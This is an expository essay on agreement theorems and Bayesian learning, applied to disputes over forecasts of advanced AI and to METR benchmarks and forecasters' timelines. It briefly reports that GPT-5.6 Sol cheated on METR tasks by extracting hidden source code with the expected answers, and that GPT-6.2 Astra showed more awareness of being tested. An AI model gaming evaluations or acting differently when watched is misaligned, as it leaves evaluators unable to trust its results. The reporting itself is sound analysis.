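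Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In a card version of Aumann's example, someone draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben want to know whether it is 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is card 4.

Suppose the card is 1. Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, so her probability for an end card is 1/2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Ann can work out Ben's probability because she knows that he has ruled out card 4. Ben can work out hers because it is 1/2 whether the card is low or high. But Ben thinks the card might be 3, in which case Ann would consider card 4 possible and would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

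The proof starts with the smallest set of cases that Ann and Ben commonly know to contain the true one. Ann's information divides this set into groups, and if her posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value in every group, say 0.4. The probability of the event given the whole set is an average over the groups, so it is also 0.4. By the same reasoning, Ben's posterior equals his probability of the event given the whole set. Since Ann and Ben have the same prior, these two probabilities are equal, and so are their posteriors. With different priors, the two probabilities could differ and the argument would fail.

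### Announcing and revising

In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) describe how people can get from private information to common knowledge. One person announces a probability, the other takes it into account and announces theirs, the first responds, and so on.

| Speaker | Probability of an end card | What the announcement reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this for any card |
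| Ben | 1/3 | The card is not 4 |
| Ann | 1/2 | The card is not 3 |
| Ben | 1/2 | Nothing more |

Ann's second announcement persuades Ben even though it only repeats her first, because once he had publicly ruled out card 4, she would have said 0 if the card had been 3.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such conversations always end in agreement if the number of possible cases is finite. Each announcement can publicly rule out some cases, but with finitely many cases this must eventually stop. The two opinions are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

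Agreement can take a long time, however. The 1982 paper also showed that two people can repeat two different probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In the 2023 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite list of announcements could be the start of a rational conversation, unless someone announces a probability of 0 or 1 and the next speaker gives a different number. For example, both people could say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4. A transcript of persistent disagreement therefore doesn't show that the speakers are irrational, and speakers who agree may still have more to learn from each other. But the proof constructs a special set of cases to fit each transcript, so it doesn't establish how common such conversations are.

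People who exchange only probabilities may also end up knowing less than if they had exchanged their evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the two results match. Each assigns probability 1/2 to a match, whatever their own result. They agree from the start and learn nothing from each other's announcements, although comparing the coins would settle the question.

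In a less extreme case from Aumann, two people consider all biases of a coin equally likely. One privately sees a head and the other a tail, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other has seen one toss, both move to 1/2 after hearing each other's probabilities. But three heads and a tail would also give 2/3, and one head and three tails would give 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may give more weight to their own tosses, and one exchange may not be enough. Further exchanges will bring them to agreement, provided they also share a prior over the number of tosses.

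### Without a common prior

In the original coin example, Ann starts at 0.9 and Ben at 0.1, and both see every toss. After one head they are at 0.96 and 0.25. Announcing these numbers, even repeatedly, won't change either person's opinion, because each could already calculate the other's number. Their posteriors are common knowledge and unequal, which Aumann's theorem allows because their priors differ.

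So the theorem helps explain how people reach agreement only if they have a reason to start from the same prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that they do, since people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann observes that his theorem might be evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He does not consider the evidence conclusive, since people who disagree may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 1998 paper in which Faruk Gul questioned whether a common prior makes sense if there was never a time before people received their private information.

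The assumption of a common prior is more often defended on the grounds that long shared experience produces one. This defence makes Aumann's theorem depend on the merging results, which support it only partly, because people who make the same forecasts may still disagree about the state, as in the band example. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that learning is a weaker foundation for common priors than economists generally assume.

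Exchanging opinions would not bring the people in the band example closer to agreement. All the signals are public, and each person knows the other's prior and model of the signals, so they would learn nothing new from hearing each other's opinions. In the 2006 version, Acemoglu and colleagues state that people in the model do not revise their views just because others disagree. They assume this to test whether learning from evidence can justify a common prior. The assumption does not show that people ought to ignore disagreement.

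### Why a buyer might wait

Acemoglu and colleagues use a simple market to show how expected disagreement affects behavior. Ben owns an asset that will pay 1 if the state is A and nothing if it is B. Ann's probability for A is π₁ = 2/3 and Ben's is π₂ = 1/3, so she values the asset more than he does. She can make him a take-it-or-leave-it offer now, or wait to make it until both have seen an endless series of public signals. The asset pays out after that.

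Suppose first that both know how often each signal occurs in each state, so they expect to agree once they have seen the signals. The asset will then be worth 1 to both or 0 to both, and Ann will gain nothing by buying it. If she buys now, she can offer Ben's valuation of 1/3 for an asset she values at 2/3. Her expected gain is π₁ − π₂ = 1/3, so they trade immediately.

Now suppose that their beliefs about the signals are those of the band example, with almost no uncertainty. Ann expects to learn the state, and she expects Ben to stay at 1/3. If she learns that the state is A, she can buy an asset that she is almost certain will pay 1 for only 1/3. If she learns that it is B, she won't buy. Her expected gain from waiting is therefore about π₁ × (1 − π₂) = 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. She waits because

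π₁ × (1 − π₂) > π₁ − π₂

| What they know about the signals | Ann's expected gain if she buys now | Her expected gain if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact frequencies | 1/3 | 0 |
| Frequencies with a tiny doubt | 1/3 | 4/9 |

The left side of the inequality exceeds the right by π₂ × (1 − π₁), here 1/9. This is the price Ben would accept times Ann's probability that the asset is worthless. If she waits, she avoids paying that price for a worthless asset.

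When Ann makes her later offer, she effectively announces that she is now convinced of A. Ben sells anyway because he thinks she has misread the signals.

Here Ann and Ben trade only after they have seen the public information, although such information is usually thought to bring opinions together and so make trade less likely. Earlier models without a common prior, such as Harrison and Kreps's 1978 model, predicted speculative trade early on because they assumed that people knew how to interpret the signals.

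The result depends on Ben giving Ann's model almost no weight. If he gave it 1% weight, as in the earlier calculation, his probability for A would end up at 0.98 when the signals convinced her of A, and he would not sell for less than 0.98. Waiting would then be worth less than 0.02 to Ann, so she would buy immediately.

### When private learning becomes common knowledge

Aumann's theorem also requires common knowledge, which people may lack if they learn separately and don't talk. Without it, they may fail to coordinate. Suppose a joint project pays off only if both Ann and Ben invest. Even if both are convinced that the project is good, Ann may hold back because she thinks Ben may not be convinced, or may doubt that she is. Ben may hold back for the same reason.

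In *Common Learning*, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008) study two people who start from a common prior and know how the signals depend on an unknown quantity. Each sees only their own signals, which may be correlated with the other person's but are independent over time. The paper proves that if each person has only finitely many possible signals and will learn the quantity, then its true value also becomes approximate common knowledge. Both people give that value a high probability, both give a high probability to both doing so, and so on at every level.

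The main step in the proof shows that doubts shrink with each further level of beliefs about the other person's beliefs. Suppose that 60% of each person's signals are favorable if the project is good, and that Ann's and Ben's signals in the same period have a correlation of 0.5. If 64% of Ann's signals have been favorable, she expects that about 62% of Ben's have been, and that he thinks about 61% of hers have been. The expected share gets closer to 60% at each level, so an unusual run of signals causes less and less doubt.

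This can fail when there are infinitely many possible signals, or when signals depend on earlier ones. Cripps, Ely and colleagues give an example of the second problem in *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* (2011). At first, Ann and Ben both receive the uninformative signal a. In each period there is, say, a 10% chance that this phase ends. When it does, one of them, chosen at random, receives one more a than the other. After that, both see only b's and c's, whose frequencies reveal the unknown quantity.

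Each person is certain to learn the quantity eventually. But if Ann has seen 20 a's, Ben has seen either 19 or 21, and she gives 21 a probability of 47%. If he has seen 21, he gives a 47% probability to her having seen 22, and so on. The chain ends with someone who has seen only a's and so has learned nothing. The value never becomes approximate common knowledge, however long they wait.

Cripps and colleagues mention work by Jakub Steiner and Colin Stewart on a similar setting, in which communication can either preserve or disrupt common learning.

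### Small mistakes about other people

People often don't hear others' opinions and have to infer them from what others do. In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) consider a population in which each person starts with some private information and then observes the actions of a random sample of others. These actions depend on tastes or attitudes to risk as well as on beliefs. People learn the truth in the long run if they are right about how such characteristics vary in the population, but even slight mistakes about this can badly distort what they learn.

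A simplified example shows how a small mistake can build up. Suppose a product has an unknown quality between 0 and 100, and people buy it if their estimate is above a personal threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so if everyone estimates the quality at 70, then 70% buy. But everyone believes that other people's thresholds are one point lower than they are. When they see that 70% have bought, they infer that the others' estimate is 69, and they adopt it. In the next round 69% buy, which suggests an estimate of 68.

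After 70 rounds everyone agrees that the product is worthless. They would reach the same conclusion about a product of quality 30 or 90, but after a different number of rounds. People in this example look only at the latest round, and anyone who remembered the earlier ones would notice the decline. Still, the example illustrates what Frick and colleagues identify as the main cause of the problem, which is that the way people update their beliefs becomes "decoupled" from the truth over time.

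They also find that the damage depends on how many possibilities people have to distinguish, and suggest simplifying what people need to learn. If the product's quality could only be 30 or 70, people would expect 31% or 71% to buy. If they then saw 70% buy, they would correctly infer the higher quality despite their one-point mistake.

### When talking helps

Even without a common prior, Ann can learn from Ben's opinion if it reflects evidence she has not seen. Suppose Ann starts with a probability of 0.9 that the coin is the heads-heavy one, and Ben starts with 0.1. Ben then watches some tosses alone and sees three more heads than tails. This multiplies his odds by 27, from 1:9 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. If Ann knows his prior, she can divide his new odds by his old ones to recover the factor of 27. Multiplying her own odds by 27 raises them from 9:1 to 243:1, a probability of 0.996.

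Ann now has all of Ben's evidence, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 0.15 to about 0.25. His private evidence had partly offset the difference between their priors, and it stopped doing so once Ann had it too.

If Ann wrongly assumes that Ben also started at 0.9, she will conclude that he must have seen one more tail than heads. She will then lower her own probability to 0.75 and agree with him exactly, although the evidence should have made her more confident. To avoid this mistake, she could ask him what his probability was before the tosses or, better, how the tosses came out.

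The same applies to disagreements about what the evidence means. In the subsidy example, Ben suspected that many studies would find an effect even if there were none. If he thinks so because he has seen journals turn down studies that found nothing, he can tell Ann, and she will have evidence about how often a's appear in state B. If he just started from a different prior, he has nothing to tell her. Aumann draws the same distinction when he writes that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an implicit exchange of information, but not when people have "innate" differences in their priors.

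## Which of the theorems' conditions hold for forecasts of advanced AI

Some people who follow AI closely expect it to be able to do most paid work within a few years, and others expect this to take decades, although both groups read much the same test results and company announcements. Whether shared evidence should lead them to agree depends on what kind of claim they disagree about.

Some claims are about the shared record itself, such as "A system passes this fixed test by the end of 2030." Anyone can look up the answer in January 2031. Other claims go beyond the record, such as the claim that gains on tests carry over to most paid work, or that AI's help with AI research compounds, so that each generation of systems speeds up work on the next (known as recursive self-improvement). Test results, sales figures and surveys are evidence about both of these claims, but there is no date by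 which the record will settle either one.

### A claim that a date settles

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that, until a system passes a certain test, the chance of one passing is the same each year, and that this chance is either 20% or 2%. Ann gives probability 0.9 to the 20% rate and 0.1 to the 2% rate, and Ben's probabilities are the reverse. These numbers are illustrative.

Ann's forecast for the coming year is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%, and Ben's is 3.8%. For a pass within the next four years, Ann's probability is 54% and Ben's is 13%. A year without a pass has a probability of 0.80 under the higher rate and 0.98 under the lower one, so each such year multiplies the odds on the higher rate by about 0.82.

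| Years without a pass | Ann's probability of the 20% rate | Ann's forecast for the next year | Ben's forecast for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 15.8% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 11.8% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 4.4% | 2.0% |

Neither forecaster rules out either rate, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and their forecasts merge. The forecasts merge slowly because a quiet year is weak evidence. Ten quiet years shift the odds slightly less than two tosses of the original coin did.

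A pass in the first year is much stronger evidence, since it is ten times as probable under the higher rate. It settles the question about this test for both of them and raises Ben's probability for the 20% rate from 0.10 to 0.53, which matters if he and Ann think the same two rates apply to a harder successor test. Ann's forecast for the first year of that test is then 19.8% and Ben's is 11.5%. The gap has shrunk from 14.4 percentage points to 8.3, more than it would have in ten years without a pass.

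The constant yearly chance is a strong assumption. If Ann instead thinks that progress will look ordinary until AI can do most AI research, and then jump, she learns almost nothing from the years before the jump, as with the late-switching mechanism in an earlier section.

### Disputes about whether a system passed

The calculation assumes that Ann and Ben will see the same result. Suppose a developer announces a pass in the first year, and Ann accepts it but Ben doesn't. Ann's forecast for the successor test rises to 19.8%. Ben counts the year as one without a pass, so his forecast falls to 3.5%. The gap between their forecasts grows from 14.4 percentage points to 16.3.

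This can happen even if neither is stubborn. If the announcement is four times as probable when the system passed as when it didn't, Ann's probability that it passed goes from 18% to 47%, and Ben's from 4% to 14%. Huttegger called this fluid evidence, where people's priors affect what they think they have observed.

A dispute of this kind followed the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, reported 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and manages what it remembers. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes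 it writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

A bet that a system would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 would have lost with the standard harness and won with a different one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the different harness gave 96.7% even with the model's reasoning effort set to none, well above the best score with the standard harness. Harnesses have also raised scores for models from other companies. One that Nvidia built took another company's model from 30.2% to clearing every level. But OpenAI's score also rose sharply with the standard harness, from 7.8% for its previous model to 62.7%.

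ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the other measures what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. Forecasters could have avoided the dispute by naming the harness in advance. They also had some warning, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July.

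METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, met a harder case in June. It measures a model's "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

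| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

If time horizons double every four months, the difference between the first figure and the last equals about 18 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a sensible way to judge one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it isn't fresh evidence that the trend continued. Someone who had expected a sudden jump could have read the same data as showing one.

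In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. Longer tasks help with the shortage of hard questions, but people still have to decide what counts as finishing a task.

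Some thresholds look like tests but don't settle disagreements. The safety policy of the AI company Anthropic includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress "attributable to AI". Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it might reach this threshold imminently. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it already had, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A better-chosen harness would not settle whether the threshold has been reached, because it concerns what caused the progress as well as how fast it was.

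### A claim that benchmarks don't settle

In state A, gains on tests carry over to most paid work, and in state B they don't. The signal is whether AI systems solve, within two years, a benchmark that its makers expected to last longer. Ann starts with a probability of 0.7 for A and Ben with 0.2, and these numbers are again illustrative.

Let p be the long-run share of such benchmarks that systems solve within two years. Ann thinks systems solve new benchmarks quickly only if they have abilities that are also useful elsewhere. Her density for p is 2p in state A and 2(1 − p) in state B. Ben thinks developers will train their systems for whatever benchmarks people watch, so systems will solve them quickly in either state. His density is 2p in both.

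Suppose the share turns out to be 90%. For Ann, the density ratio f_B/f_A is 0.2/1.8 = 1/9, and for Ben it is 1. By Lemma 1, Ann's final probability for A is about 0.95 and Ben's stays at 0.2.

| Benchmarks | Solved within two years | Ann's probability of A | Ben's probability of A | Ann's forecast for the next benchmark | Ben's forecast for the next benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
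| 10 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| no limit | 90% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both come to predict that the next benchmark will fall, but the gap between their probabilities for A grows from 0.5 to 0.75. Ben gave the first benchmark a higher chance of falling than Ann did, so its fall surprised him less, though she might accuse him of ignoring the evidence.

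Giving some credit to the other person's model helps much less here than in the band example, where 1% was enough to take Ben from 0.33 to 0.98. If Ben gives 25% weight to Ann's view of what happens in state B, then at a share of 90% his density for B falls only from 1.8 to 1.4, and his final probability for A rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Ann's model helped more in the band example because Ben had no good explanation of his own for the share they saw, whereas here he has one from the start.

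People in the actual dispute hold similar views. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of rapid progress, has called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes. Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a benchmark needs tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, which favors clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Even Kwa and colleagues open by saying that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear.

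Naam compares the benchmarks with records of how AI companies use their own systems. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These records are better evidence about paid work than another benchmark would be, although they cover AI research, which is not typical of most jobs.

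The size of the gap matters less than whether it is closing. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which would take about twenty months if performance on real tasks improved as fast as in METR's chart. Naam finds that it improved much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October. But the company's records don't follow a fixed set of tasks. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI warns staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the success rate understates the progress.

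Ann and Ben can also emphasize different figures from OpenAI's records, such as a doubled success rate for Ann and a 25% result for Ben. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the success rate for tasks of this length doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

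### Whether the priors allow for the same outcomes

Absolute continuity is easy to satisfy for claims with a deadline, since only finitely many results are possible by then.

Absolute continuity can fail for claims without a deadline. Suppose Ann keeps her two rates, both of which imply with probability 1 that a system eventually passes the test. Ben now gives 0.3 to no system ever passing it and 0.7 to the 2% rate, so he gives positive probability to something Ann excludes. After fifty years without a pass, his probability for "never" has risen to 0.54, while hers is still zero. Yet their forecasts of a pass in the next year are close, at 0.9% for Ben and 2.0% for Ann. As with Nielsen and Stewart's polarization, the disagreement is total only about an event that no finite record can settle.

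A more harmful failure would occur if someone were certain, whatever the evidence, that current methods can't produce some ability. Firm predictions don't always reflect such certainty. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even once they could solve its games. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation reported that its expectation had been wrong, so it had evidently left room for the opposite result.

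For the claim about paid work, the condition holds in the benchmark example, but it brings together only Ann's and Ben's forecasts of the next benchmark.

### Whether people agree on what the evidence means

In the yearly-chance example, Ann and Ben had to agree on how probable a quiet year was under each rate, because the rate determined that probability. The claims about paid work and compounding don't specify how probable the evidence would be if they were true, and the condition that people agree on these likelihoods clearly fails.

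People reacted very differently to a METR report on Anthropic published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain.

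Some prominent people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill, according to Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI. Others doubted the report's rigor, or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Mowshowitz found the situation grim but changed his opinion only slightly, since he had already expected something like this. Evidence that a person fully expected cannot change their opinion much, so his small change doesn't show that he dismissed the report.

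People differed partly because they did not have all the same evidence. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at publicly released models could see one sudden step in progress and otherwise no acceleration. The merging theorems assume that people condition on the same observations, but here some had seen internal results that others could only hear about.

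People also choose which evidence to take seriously. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that those who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. A person who disregards what insiders say gives their statements a likelihood ratio close to 1. That could be right, if insiders would say the same things whichever view is correct. But two people who disagree about whether they would will draw different conclusions from the same interview.

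Acemoglu and colleagues' result about agreement in the medium run offers little help, because Ann and Ben are far from sure how often AI systems would beat benchmarks if gains did not carry over.

### Whether the evidence can tell the states apart

The benchmark example fails the identification condition because a share of 90% is possible in both states. Faster progress at Anthropic also fails it as evidence that AI's help with research compounds, because either compounding or greater spending could produce that progress. According to Infobae, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much came from AI.

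Even if AI caused the whole doubling, that would not show that its help compounds. Suppose one model predicts that AI doubles the speed of research once, and another predicts that it does so with every generation. Both predict a doubling after the first generation, so observing one gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Their predictions first differ at the second generation, when one predicts twice the original speed and the other four times. Until then, anyone who favors the compounding model is relying on their prior or on other evidence about what might slow research down. METR saw no sign of major obstacles over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident.

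*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that measures of AI, unlike the Celsius scale, don't have units of constant size. A higher score usually indicates a more capable model, but equal steps in score may correspond to very unequal steps in ability. People who agree that an index is growing twice as fast as before can therefore still disagree about whether AI capability is.

### How many independent observations there are

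An evaluator can run thousands of tests, but their results are far from independent. A few companies build the leading models by similar methods, so a new technique can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. If the results of any two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the formula in an earlier section implies that ten benchmarks would provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. Adding more benchmarks could never raise that above 2. Naam notes that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes a model's results in a single score, correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. A person who counts the two trends as separate confirmations of rapid progress is largely counting the same evidence twice.

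There are even fewer observations for long tasks, where they matter most. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more, according to the technology site The Decoder. The new tasks in the November update should help.

Some errors also affect a whole series. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and testing more models would not remove it. The data are therefore fairly solid for forecasting the rate of growth, but such an error would shift the forecast date on which AI reaches a given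 task length by nearly five months in either direction.

The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times would be too short for those tasks in particular, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

The theorems about known or unknown frequencies also assume that the relation between a signal and the state stays the same, which is doubtful for AI tests. According to the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor had. A good result from such a model may be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Evaluators, like the people whose coin changed every ten tosses, may have to start learning what the signals mean again before they have finished.

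### Evidence that would restore identification

More benchmarks of the same kind would not bring Ann and Ben to agree, because both expect systems to solve them. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its models predict text before any further training, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. This might measure progress more consistently, but it would not bring them to agree either, because someone who doubts that better test scores lead to better work could also doubt that better text prediction does.

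Ann and Ben could instead look for cases where they already know the state. Suppose they find several occupations in which AI systems did well on the relevant tests years ago but took over little of the work. If systems had solved only 30% of those occupations' benchmarks within two years, Ben would have to accept that rapid success is unusual when gains don't carry over. A share of 90% elsewhere would then be evidence for A. If systems had solved 90% of them, Ann would have to accept that such success is common in state B, and her probability would fall back towards 0.7. Either way they would agree on how to interpret the benchmarks, but in the second case they would still disagree about the state because their priors differ.

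They could also measure paid work by drawing a random sample of tasks that customers had paid for, giving these to AI systems and asking the customers to judge the results. METR's November update came closer to this by using tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Repeating this with later models would show whether such work improves along with the scores on coding tasks. A single round can't distinguish their views, because Ann may also have expected failure at this stage.

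To test whether AI's help with research compounds, the evidence has to separate that help from the effect of computing power. A company could give similar research teams the same computing budget, vary only their access to AI, and repeat the experiment with each generation of models. If the help compounds, the advantage of the teams with access should grow from one generation to the next. Opinion surveys are a poor substitute. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, and according to the iXBT report, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. That shows how much they value the agents, but not how much the agents speed up research. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that they worked up to 12 times as fast, partly because speeding up one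 person's work doesn't speed up the whole company's by the same amount.

Such experiments will persuade both sides only if they agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Suppose Ann and Ben now put the probability that gains carry over at 0.95 and 0.2. They agree that AI has a 60% chance of succeeding in a trial of paid work if gains carry over and a 10% chance if they don't, and that the trials are independent in either case. Two successes would take Ann to 0.999 and Ben to 0.90. If six trials all failed, Ann would fall to 0.14 and Ben to 0.002. These figures are also illustrative, but they show how little evidence could be enough once people agree on what it means. If Ben waits until after the first success to say that the trial was too easy, he and Ann will again disagree about what the evidence means, as they did with the benchmarks.

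## How forecasts of advanced AI have moved as evidence came in

Forecasters' published revisions give a rough check on whether real disagreements about AI behave like Ann's and Ben's. One of the fullest records is that of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who work together and see much the same evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, list each man's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of existing. They now define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

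| When they made the forecasts | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 |

The early entries are rough, and some come from remarks about slightly different milestones. Still, most of the gap closed between 2021 and the end of 2024, almost entirely because Lifland changed his forecast. He expected to wait about five times as long as Kokotajlo did in 2021 and about twice as long by April 2025. That ratio had hardly changed by January 2026.

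Some of these changes were responses to evidence. Lifland moved his date ten years earlier in 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, in mathematics and general knowledge. But he attributes part of a later move to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo pushed his date back a year in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The record therefore doesn't show how much the two men learned from the evidence and how much they learned from each other.

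In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster says they usually state probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, to avoid chains of people deferring to one another.

### Changes of model and changes of mind

Some revisions came from a new model of AI progress. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) put the automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier models had. *AI Futures Model* also notes that in 1988 Hans Moravec used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict AGI in 2010, and that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

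The merging theorems don't cover revisions like these. They describe people who start with a fixed prior and condition on each observation, whereas someone who replaces a model has found a fault in the prior itself. The new model may well be better, but Bayes' rule doesn't imply that two people who each replace their models will end up closer together.

The next update drew on both new data and a reinterpretation of old data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when the "automated coder" milestone would arrive, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

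Kokotajlo and Lifland had both shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three-year tasks completed with 80% reliability to one-year tasks, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. So a sizeable part of his revision came from changing how he interpreted METR's data, and someone less impressed by the model could accept all of the data without making that change.

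In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They added two ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift was 2 and that an automated coder corresponds to about 20. He expected the uplift minus one to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

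But his starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible uplift, and with that value the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because he had to guess parameters for each method and all three trends follow the same few companies. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have chosen values that confirm their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

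The August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so a comparison with April reflects both a change of opinion and a change in what was being forecast. By 24 November the AI Futures Project had published no further update.

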